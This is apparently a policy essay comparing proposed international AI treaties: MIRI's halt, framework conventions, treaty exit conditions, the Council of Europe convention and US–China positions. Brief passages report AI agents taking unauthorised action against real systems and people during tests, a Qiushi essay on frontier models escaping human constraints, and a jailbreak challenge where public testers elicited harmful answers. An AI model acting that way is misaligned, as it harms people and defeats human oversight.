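The main drawback is delay. Villalobos and Maas compared the dates on which earlier framework conventions and their follow-up agreements entered into force:

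| Framework convention | Later agreement | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change (1994) | Kyoto Protocol (2005) | 11 years |
| Climate change (1994) | Paris Agreement (2016) | 22 years |
| Biological diversity (1993) | Cartagena Protocol (2003) | 10 years |
| Biological diversity (1993) | Nagoya Protocol (2014) | 21 years |
| Ozone layer (1988) | Montreal Protocol (1989) | Less than 4 months |

Even the ozone timetable would be slow for AI. States took almost four years from adopting the ozone convention to bringing the Montreal Protocol into force. MIRI has cited two rates at which the compute needed for a given capability falls, the slower of which is threefold a year. At that rate, the compute needed would fall more than 60-fold in the time the ozone agreements took, and almost 60,000-fold in ten years, though nobody can be sure the trend would last that long.

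General duties can also do some harm while states wait for a protocol, because reluctant governments may treat the minimum as all they have to do. The delay probably stems from disagreements that predate the convention. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states resort to a framework convention when they are already deadlocked, so they are likely to find the protocols difficult too.

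Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, for example, set detailed rules for moving waste between countries but left the question of who pays for damage to a later protocol. An AI convention could similarly ban certain systems at once, have an international institution verify compliance from the start, and leave disputed subjects to later protocols. To prevent long delays, it could list the protocols that states must negotiate and perhaps set deadlines for them. It could also make access to markets, or to some of the benefits of AI, depend on compliance.

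The hybrid works only if states already agree on something worth banning. Villalobos and Maas point to UN General Assembly resolutions as evidence of common ground, but those resolutions call for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and don't commit states to a ban. They also see a growing view among governments and experts that some types of AI are unacceptable, such as highly advanced AI that can plan over longer periods. That mostly described future systems when they wrote in 2024. By 2026 companies were selling AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and a ban in those words might well have covered them. The hybrid therefore brings back the problem of unclear definitions in the clauses that would bind states first. It also doesn't settle how to punish a powerful state, although the threat of losing market access would help against smaller ones.

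Ullah and Sohail (2025), in *Regulating AI Across Borders*, propose a similar compromise. They argue that states urgently need a binding treaty, and would give it tiered obligations, annexes for different sectors and a Global AI Observatory. The annexes might let states tighten the rules for one sector without reopening the whole treaty. But general-purpose models don't belong to any one sector, so their developers would need separate rules.

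### Separate treaties for separate problems

*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance*, a May 2026 essay in a University of California, Davis law journal, questions whether a treaty could or should regulate a technology as widespread as AI. It compares AI with earlier technologies and distinguishes coordination problems from cooperation problems. In a coordination problem, such as choosing a technical standard, every country benefits from following the same rule. In a cooperation problem, such as limiting weapons, each country wants the others to show restraint but is tempted to cheat.

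The essay recommends a separate regime for each well-defined problem. Its main example is armed conflict, especially autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human decisions. When the subject is narrow, negotiators have less to disagree about and states know better what they are giving up, which reduces objections about sovereignty and acting too early.

The example of autonomous weapons isn't very encouraging, however. States began discussing them under the UN's convention on conventional weapons in 2014 and by 2023, according to Maas, had produced mostly non-binding guidelines and political declarations. A narrow subject evidently doesn't guarantee agreement when the leading military powers want to keep the technology.

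Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that narrow treaties on weapons of mass destruction generally contain more specific duties and stronger checks than framework conventions do, but they worry that a collection of narrow treaties would leave gaps and sometimes conflict. An agreement on autonomous weapons, for instance, would leave companies free to train models of any size, so it would not address the danger that most concerns MIRI. States could negotiate a separate treaty on superintelligence, but it would be quite like the MIRI draft.

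### A new international organisation

In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), Jianyun Huang, an international lawyer at Sun Yat-sen University in China, proposes a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Huang takes up an idea that the Chinese government put forward in July 2025 and asks what legal form it should have. The proposal borrows from several existing bodies:

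- Like the IAEA, the organisation would have a treaty behind it and could check whether states comply. Huang recognises that the IAEA's members often reach deadlock, and would start with a framework convention and add protocols as states agree on them.
- Committees of experts would set technical standards, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. A country that departs from one of its aviation standards has to notify it, and Huang credits this openness for the near-universal adoption of its standards.
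- Affected communities, developers and governments would have an equal voice in an advisory council. Huang adapts this from the International Labour Organization, where employers and workers vote alongside governments.
- Countries would pool money and equipment for particular projects, as they do at the CERN physics laboratory. One project would share computing power, and another would test frontier models.

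Huang would also have advanced countries pay for a fund to transfer technology to poorer ones. Every state would have equal standing in the organisation's main assembly, which would address Kenya's complaint that under the MIRI draft it would take on duties without a vote. Expert committees could keep technical rules up to date more easily than diplomats could amend a treaty.

The plan does much less about enforcement. Notifying others works in aviation partly because countries can refuse to let unsafe aircraft land. Under the same notification rule, a state could announce that it was exceeding a cap on training and carry on. Huang also leaves military AI to separate treaties, so a government could move a forbidden training run to a military laboratory. The MIRI draft and the compute cap treaty both cover military projects for this reason.

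A new organisation would probably take a long time to become effective. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed what became the IAEA, which opened in 1957. Maas notes that another decade passed before it took a leading role in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and that it gained much stronger verification powers only in 1997.

Maas also asks whether there should be one central body at all. A single organisation would stop governments from taking each dispute to whichever forum suited them, and small countries could follow one body more easily than a dozen. But it might be slow to change, and the most reluctant members could hold down its standards. In practice, states rarely create one institution to deal with every part of a problem.

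### Existing law and limits on developers

Some lawyers would begin with rules that already bind states. An article in Just Security argues that most international rules are general enough to cover AI through "evolutionary interpretation", in which lawyers apply an old rule to new circumstances. For example, the International Court of Justice has held that the ban on the use of force applies regardless of the weapon used. This approach avoids the objection that binding rules come too early, as well as the long wait for ratification.

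But existing law doesn't contain a training limit or provide inspectors, and interpretation can add only so much. Maas doubts that a court would read the old Hague ban on bombing from balloons as covering weapons in orbit. Courts are also slow and usually act only after a dispute has begun.

Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that international legal efforts to regulate AI are urgently needed in light of warnings from the heads of technology companies. Harold Koh was the US State Department's chief lawyer from 2009 to 2013. Scher and colleagues cite one such warning from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has put the chance of something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%.

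Amodei's warning is good evidence that campaigners didn't invent the danger. He is chief executive of a company that would bear some of the cost of a treaty, so he has an obvious reason to play the danger down. But the warning doesn't show what a treaty should require or whether a rival would comply with it.

Craig Martin and Michael Kelly address the rivalry directly in a two-part proposal from November 2026. In the first part, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Just Security, 2026), they argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the second, they argue for verifiable limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI.

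If they are right, the two governments have a reason to agree and a way to check on each other. That reason depends on what the governments believe, however, since a state that thought catastrophe very unlikely could still gain by cheating. Audits could also miss hidden projects, since auditors can examine only the developers they know about. Including deployment improves on a simple training cap, because developers now get so much extra capability from how they run their models.

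### How long the limits would last

All these treaties would need rules for revision and exit, because the danger from AI may turn out to be larger or smaller than states expected. The MIRI draft lets its governing bodies change thresholds without a new treaty. Finke examines when a limit on training should end, assuming an agreement between China and NATO members that some countries with weaker AI industries do not join.

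Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can't withdraw on its own from a treaty with no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Under Article 54, the parties can end a treaty at any time if they all agree.

Article 62 lets a state leave a treaty when circumstances change fundamentally, but only if the change was unforeseen, affects something essential to the parties' consent, and radically transforms the duties that remain. Finke suggests that the emergence of an outsider with a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties might qualify. That seems doubtful for the MIRI draft, since it has an article on how to deal with such an outsider and a state could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen one.

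Most arms control treaties avoid the problem by letting a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. In 2002 the United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, so that it could build defences against attacks by terrorists and hostile states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993, changed its mind before the notice period ended, and announced it again in 2003. Many countries still don't accept that it has left.

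Finke surveyed agreements ranging from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found that none defines a success that would bring the agreement to an end. Finke therefore considers several conditions under which states might raise a limit on AI training. The table shows how well each condition would track the actual risk, how easily the parties could verify it, and how much of their sovereignty it would preserve.

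| Condition for raising the limit | Tracks the risk | Verifiable | Preserves sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so all parties must agree to end the treaty | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed date passes | Low | High | Medium |
| A state withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No AI-related incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium |
| States create a global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
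| Safety research and preparedness improve enough | High | Medium | Medium |
| A new body writes the conditions later | Depends on the conditions | Depends on the conditions | High |

The rating for an absence of incidents seems too high. Safe use of today's models wouldn't show that much larger ones are safe, and Finke points out that someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose.

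Progress in safety is the most relevant condition, but it is hard to judge. In one test that Finke describes, people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the organisers opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised its limit too soon. States could instead ask a council of experts to judge progress, but a government that disagreed with the council about the risk might not accept its verdict.

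Finke recommends a five-year agreement. At the start, the parties would create an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. Those conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties couldn't agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events occurred.

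Finke bases the notice period on how fast an outsider might catch up. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so Finke reasons that a party given that much notice could still stay ahead of an outsider that had just obtained enough chips. The MIRI draft's notice period is three times as long. Finke's version would be easier for governments to accept, but it would give the remaining parties much less time to respond when one left.

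A bigger problem with the five-year term is that a government that wanted to resume the race could end the limits by rejecting every proposed condition and refusing an extension. Finke notes that developers might also spend the last years preparing for the expiry date. As one remedy, Finke suggests letting a smaller group of parties approve the next phase, although the countries outside that group would then have less say over their own AI industries.

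### Ending MIRI's halt

Scher and colleagues don't set a fixed term for their halt, which would last until developers can build superintelligence safely.

Some AI safety researchers who support international limits complain that this is not a plan for ending the halt. They would let developers build more capable models under close control and use those models to speed up alignment research. The MIRI draft restricts much of that work, so they expect it to slow the research that would make it possible to end the halt. They also doubt that an agreement could last long enough for slower research to succeed. In war games that some of them have run, agreements of this kind often broke down.

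Defenders of the draft reply that it provides a way out, because it creates an authority that can change the rules once developers have credible evidence of safety. They think specifying much more now would be a mistake, since officials will know far more about the problem by then. Safety researchers who needed more computing power could also ask the authority for it. MIRI does not want a permanent ban. Scher and colleagues propose several conditions for ending the halt, which Finke summarises as a consensus that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring.

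The reply is convincing about the procedure but not about how soon anyone could use it. The Executive Council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the limits in place after the other was satisfied that AI was safe. Disagreement would end Finke's agreement but prolong MIRI's halt. A longer halt is safer if MIRI is right about the danger, but harmful if it is wrong. The critics argue that if the Council did start to approve larger models, it would be running much the same controlled programme that they want to begin now.

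## What happened when governments negotiated a binding AI treaty

Governments have completed one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention. Comparing its public drafts shows how officials defined AI and decided whether the rules would apply to private companies and whether security agencies would be exempt.

In 2019, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, began studying whether an AI treaty was feasible. A new committee wrote the text between June 2022 and March 2024, according to the European Commission (2025), and the treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The EU took part in the talks, as did eleven states from outside the organisation: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Representatives of civil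 society, universities and industry, 68 in total, attended as observers. Neither China nor any African country took part.

The convention mostly applies existing human rights law to AI. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) stresses that the convention creates no new human rights. If a city used AI to decide who gets housing benefit, the state would have to ensure that applicants could learn enough about the system to challenge a decision and had somewhere to complain. People would also have to know when they were dealing with a machine. Governments must keep assessing the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and take steps to reduce them. Most of these duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state whose existing laws already meet them need not pass new ones.

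### From the first draft to the final text

The first of the four versions compared here is the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from January of that year. In July the committee's chair issued a *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Council of Europe (2023) published another draft in December, which included alternative wordings where governments still disagreed.

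| Version | What counts as AI | Private companies | National security |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Systems that do work normally requiring human intelligence and assist or replace human judgement | Covered, like public bodies | Only national defence is excluded |
| July 2023 | Systems that generate content, or assist or replace human decisions | Covered, like public bodies | States may limit the principles only where existing law already lets them |
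| December 2023 | The OECD's definition | Three rival options | Four rival options, plus an exclusion for defence |
| Final text, 2024 | The OECD's definition | States must address the risks but choose how | States need not apply the convention, and defence is excluded |

Defining AI was easier than the rest of the negotiation. The January draft referred to AI "as defined herein and in the domestic law of each Party", which might have let a government narrow the treaty by changing its own law, but the July draft dropped that phrase. In November 2023 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, revised its own definition, and the committee adopted it within six weeks. It describes AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. According to the explanatory report, this excludes simpler software that only follows rules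 written by people. A basic thermostat, which the compute cap treaty arguably covers, would therefore probably fall outside the convention. States may add detail to the definition in their own law but may not narrow it.

Negotiators could agree on a broad definition of AI partly because the treaty's duties apply only where a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Anyone drafting a prohibition could borrow that definition, but would still have to define superintelligence and set a training limit.

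### Private companies

Both earlier drafts treated companies and public authorities alike. By December, one option kept that approach. Under another, states would only have been asked to take "appropriate steps" on private companies, and under a third they would have dealt with private risks "progressively". CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe's AI treaty*, an article from a civil society project, names the United States, Canada, Britain and Japan as the governments that wanted states to be able to exempt private businesses from some rules.

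The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, was part of the EU's delegation. It made its objections public as the last round of talks opened in March 2024. The EDPS (2024) argued that limiting the treaty to public authorities would contradict the committee's instructions to write an instrument that applied across sectors.

The final text is a compromise. Every party must address the risks that private companies create, either by applying the convention's principles to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice but can change it later. Under the explanatory report, voluntary measures count as appropriate, so a government could try to meet this duty with promises from its AI companies.

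Reviewers criticized the convention's scope. Karine Caunes of CAIDP, an AI policy research and advocacy group, regretted that it did not fully cover the private sector, which has the AI systems with the greatest impact. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that the unclear scope makes the law less certain and predictable. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, urged member states to apply the convention fully to private companies when they ratify it.

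In the declarations so far, Norway said it will apply the principles to companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply them through its AI Act, which it had already passed, so companies in Europe may notice little difference. The clause still makes the treaty better than the one the EDPS feared, which would have covered only the public sector, because a state that does nothing about private AI would be in breach.

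### National security, research and bans

The security exemption widened as the talks went on. In July 2023, ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) publicised a joint civil society appeal against blanket exemptions for defence or national security. The chair's draft that month would largely have met this demand. Five months later, all four rival options gave states more freedom than that draft, although three covered only "essential" security interests.

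The final text drops the word "essential". It also weakens a condition. Most of the December options exempted security work only "if" a state carried it out in line with international law, but the final text exempts it "with the understanding that" the state will do so. The exemption applies no matter who does the work, so it covers a company building a system for an intelligence agency.

Opinio Juris calls this a "blanket exemption". The description fits the convention itself, but other human rights treaties still apply to security agencies, and the convention generally covers ordinary police work. It also covers the civilian uses of systems that have both civilian and security uses. The Parliamentary Assembly proposed narrowing the exemption, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, but foreign ministers adopted the convention in May 2024 with the exemption still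 in it.

The convention also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption matters more for frontier AI than the security clause does, because training a model is research and development. A company could train a model far above the MIRI draft's ceiling, and the convention might not apply until the company released it.

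The treaty could apply sooner if tests are risky. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and two developers disclosed cases of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. A lawyer could reasonably argue that such tests fall outside the treaty's research exemption.

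The July and December drafts would have required each state to set up a way to ban or temporarily halt uses of AI that it considered incompatible with human rights. By March 2024 the EDPS was "deeply concerned" that the text contained no red lines, meaning uses that the treaty itself prohibits, and no clear criteria for choosing any. The final version requires each state only to assess whether it needs a ban, so a government can decide against one and still comply fully.

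### How the convention checks compliance

Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must report on what it has done to a Conference of the Parties, in which all parties take part equally. The conference can make non-binding recommendations and help settle disputes if both sides agree. It meets only when most of the parties or the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers ask it to.

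If one party thinks another is ignoring the convention, it can raise the matter with that party, and perhaps at the conference. It cannot demand an inspection or go to court under the convention, which provides no penalties. The December draft contained a disputed article on protecting whistleblowers, but the final text has no such article. The MIRI draft relies on whistleblowers to expose hidden projects.

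Each state must have an independent body oversee compliance. It can give the job to an existing regulator, or to part of a government department if that part is sufficiently independent.

The main legal criticism is that these bodies have no firm standard to enforce. The EDPS found the draft so general and "largely declarative" that states would inevitably apply it differently. One country might let employers screen job applicants with an AI system while its neighbour banned the practice, and both could be complying. Stricter reporting wouldn't fix that, because reviewers would still have no definite standard to compare the reports with.

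Residents of Council of Europe member states can take a government to the European Court of Human Rights over the rights underlying the treaty, but only for breaching the European Convention on Human Rights. People in the United States and Japan have no equivalent court.

The Council of Europe can also check compliance much more strictly when its members want it to. Its 1987 convention against torture lets a committee of experts visit any place in a member state where the authorities hold people, including prisons and police cells. The negotiators therefore chose to give the AI convention weak checks, and the Council's rules did not force them to.

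### Whether the weaker text won more support

Defenders of the convention say that vague wording was needed to bring in so many countries. The Parliamentary Assembly accepted that the committee had to accommodate different legal and political traditions, which made the provisions general and abstract. Stoyanova likewise argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that readers need to understand the treaty in the context of its negotiation, which affected how it covers public authorities and companies.

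The signatures give this defence some support. All four governments that reportedly wanted room to exempt companies signed the treaty, Britain and the United States on the day it opened for signature and Canada and Japan in February 2025. Some of them might well not have signed a stricter text.

By 23 October 2026, the convention had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, according to the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page kept by the Dutch government. The signatories were 15 Council of Europe members, the EU and five of the eleven outside states that had joined the talks.

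The convention was not in force. It needed five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU had ratified it but isn't a member, so at least four more parties had to ratify, including three Council of Europe members. None of the EU's 27 countries had signed separately, but the EU's ratification covers their territory.

The compromise led the four governments to sign the treaty, but two years later none of them had ratified it. The only party to ratify already had a stricter law of its own. The negotiators may still have been right to compromise, since the four could ratify later, but it is too early to count their signatures as a success.

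### No duty aimed at general-purpose models

Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that matter to AI policy but have no frontier developer of their own. They left the convention out of their main analysis because it doesn't define general-purpose AI or mention either of the dangers they treat as specific to such models (loss of human control and help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons). Eight jurisdictions in their sample negotiated or signed the convention, but Schwab and colleagues conclude that none of them gained a duty directed at general-purpose AI by doing so.

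The convention can still apply to general-purpose models. If a welfare office used a chatbot to turn down claims, the convention's rules on information and complaints would apply whatever model the chatbot ran on. But those rules cover how a model is used, while the drafts published by campaign groups are mostly about whether anyone may train it.

### Comparison with the prohibition drafts

A treaty banning superintelligence would need firm rules where these negotiators allowed the most flexibility. The MIRI draft covers private developers, military projects and research. If states added the convention's exemptions to it, the draft would outlaw hardly any projects to build superintelligence, because a government could classify a forbidden training run as national security work or unreleased research, and let its companies regulate themselves.

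The slow pace is also discouraging. Seven years after work began, the treaty was still not in force, even though these governments shared a human rights tradition and were asking relatively little of one another. The United States and China have less in common and would have to give up much more.

But the Council of Europe's founding statute puts national defence outside its remit, so the negotiators could not have covered military AI even if they had all wanted to. Their exclusion of defence is therefore weak evidence of what governments would accept in arms control talks, which focus on military projects.

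How much a state cares whether others comply also depends on whom a breach would harm. If Norway broke the AI convention, most of the victims would be in Norway, so Japan would have little reason to want inspectors in Oslo. A government that shared MIRI's view of superintelligence would fear a breach anywhere, so it would have a much stronger reason to demand inspections and to accept them in return.

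A ban on superintelligence would also need fewer countries at the start. The MIRI draft depends mainly on the United States and China, and China did not take part in the Strasbourg negotiations.

The Council of Europe has produced an outright ban before, in its protocol against cloning human beings, which the EDPS cited as a model for red lines on AI. The protocol opened for signature in January 1998, less than a year after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. No large industry depended on human cloning, so the ban was much easier to accept than a cap on AI training would be, but Britain and Germany still did not join.

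## How the United States and China responded

The MIRI draft depends mainly on the governments of the United States and China. Neither appears to have commented publicly on it or the other four proposals. Their statements are about international AI governance in general, so the only way to estimate what they would accept is to compare those statements with the drafts.

### The American rejection of global governance

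The United States used to support UN work on AI. In March 2024, under President Biden, it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which members adopted without a vote. Policy changed soon after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. At the Paris summit three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In July the administration published its AI Action Plan, a strategy for keeping the United States ahead in AI. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that one of the plan's aims is to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

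Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that he totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). According to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, the administration argued that the UN was the wrong place to manage AI and that countries should keep control of their own AI policies, and it preferred to work with like-minded countries.

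Kratsios also called existential risk an "ideological fixation". CSIS takes this as a sign that the administration doubts AI poses any large-scale danger that would justify global rules.

The administration did support verification for at least one weapons treaty. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, and said he hoped the UN could help. The plan would not limit AI itself.

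Kratsios repeated the rejection at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He argued that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", as quoted in New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI developers to improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported it. Trump called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026).

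Ten days after Amodei's essay, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that Trump promised to watch the technology through the Department of Justice and refused to "stifle growth" of something he described as bigger than the industrial revolution. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

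The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The wording is slightly softer than in 2025, because Kratsios accepted that governments will talk and objected only to where the talks might lead.

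These are political statements, and the published quotations don't mention a draft treaty. "Globalist scheme" could equally describe a worldwide cap on training or the much looser framework for managing AI risks that António Guterres had proposed earlier the same day.

### Which drafts the American objections affect

The objection to international bodies applies most strongly to the CIGI plan, with its council and monitoring agency, and to the web version of the MIRI draft, in which a majority of fifteen states could outvote the United States. It applies less to MIRI's November text, which gives the United States a veto. But that text would also put foreign inspectors in American data centres, which an administration that complains of centralized control would be unlikely to welcome. The objection applies least to the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, because national governments would enforce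 it.

Trump's refusal to slow the industry affects all the prohibition drafts, no matter who runs the institutions. One of his reasons, according to an Associated Press report (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*), is that slowing down would help China catch up. McBride and Thierer make the same argument in their essay. It is a much weaker objection to an agreement that also binds China, unless the administration expects China to cheat.

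The administration's doubt about the danger is the hardest objection for the drafters to overcome. Negotiators could offer the United States more votes or fewer inspections, but a government that considers the threat a hoax has little reason to give anything up for protection from it.

The administration does accept extensive government power over AI, as long as the US government holds it. Trump boasted of having "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Roytburg reports that the administration stalled the release of the company's Mythos model. A later president who took the danger more seriously would therefore inherit some of the means to make American developers comply with a treaty, but would still need a way to enforce it on China.

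### China's support for governance through the UN

China has taken nearly the opposite position from the United States on international institutions. President Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In 2025, at the Security Council meeting where Kratsios rejected global governance of AI, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for an urgent international consensus on it, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025).

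China has also built its own institutions. It leads a group of UN members that promotes "capacity-building", or helping developing countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI. China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the group that global governance of AI "must keep pace with the times" (Fu 2026, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*).

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose legal form Jianyun Huang analysed, is more ambitious. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan. China launched it a year later with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, writes that it is pitched to the developing world as a way to share AI instead of leaving a few American companies dominant.

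Fu spoke at the same Security Council meeting as Kratsios, on 23 September 2026. The Chinese news brief *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (Yicai, 2026) summarises his speech. Fu asked states to give equal weight to development and security, and defended every country's right to choose its own AI technology, products and services. He criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, and encouraged open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt.

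On safety, Fu called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to address risks that arise within AI systems and from their use. Fu said states should stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI. They should also avoid an arms race in military AI, and humans should always make the final decision.

### Whether that support extends to limits

The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. That is fair, but a government can accept oversight without accepting a limit on how powerful AI may become. Yicai's summary of Fu's speech mentions no such limit, and several of Fu's points would be hard to reconcile with one.

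The MIRI draft's restrictions on selling AI chips to outsiders could look very much like an exclusive small circle to a Chinese diplomat. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, told the Security Council that measures taken for safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American controls on chip exports or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open-source ones. Xi's main requests that week included looser chip controls, whereas the MIRI draft would make it harder for China to get advanced chips.

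A cap on training would also weaken what China offers poorer countries. Under the MIRI draft, Chinese companies could keep giving away models they had already trained, but they could not train a new one on the scale of DeepSeek-V3. A country such as Kenya might still get a useful free model, but later versions would improve more slowly.

Before the General Assembly met in September 2026, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Neither China nor the United States backed the call. China's absence is only moderate evidence that it opposes binding limits, because it might have preferred not to join a European initiative.

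Shortly before meeting Xi on 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." Xi didn't repeat this. Standing next to Trump a few hours later, he said that AI development must always be "under human control". This sounds closer to the MIRI draft than anything Trump has said, but it is compatible with almost any policy. The head of a company racing to build superintelligence could agree with it, since most such companies say they intend to control what they build.

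The best evidence that Chinese views may be changing is a November 2026 essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It says frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warns that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

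Party officials read Qiushi to learn how the leadership thinks, so the essay suggests that they can now discuss human extinction as a serious policy problem. That removes one obstacle to a treaty. McBride and Thierer's view that China would use safety talks only to slow the United States is harder to defend if the party is giving its own officials the same warning. But the essay doesn't commit the government to anything, and China could recognise the danger and still refuse American inspectors.

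Fu spoke in more general terms when he returned to the Security Council on 24 November. According to People's Daily Online's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), he told members that AI could help keep the peace or worsen conflicts, and that states should cooperate so that the technology benefits humanity.

### The agreement on AI incidents

While Trump was publicly rejecting international control, his officials were negotiating with China. Officials from the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026.

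Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington insight into China's progress, risks and vulnerabilities. That gives the United States a reason to talk even if it never intends to accept a limit, but it also gives China a reason to say as little as possible.

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent said he wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". The proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). This made it easier to agree on, because neither side had to give up anything in their main dispute over AI.

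The two governments announced the result on 25 and 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which have the same two parts:

- a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November
- a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents

The White House calls its AI talks with China the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said both sides had agreed to use "Super Intelligence", according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026), but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), like the State Council, refers only to AI.

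The American name for the dialogue is misleading to readers of the treaty drafts, which use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than humans. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new word for AI in general, including today's chatbots. The dialogue may therefore not cover AI far more capable than humans, and its existence doesn't mean that either government has taken up a proposal to ban such AI.

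### Its legal status

The arrangement is almost certainly a political commitment, not a treaty. As the summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders had not reached a formal AI agreement. Each government then described the arrangement in its own words.

In 1978 the International Court of Justice held that a joint communiqué can be a binding agreement, depending on its terms and the circumstances, but that one issued by the Greek and Turkish prime ministers had not committed their states to bring a dispute to the court. By that test, the AI arrangement looks weak. Its published terms don't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one, so it is hard to say what either state must do.

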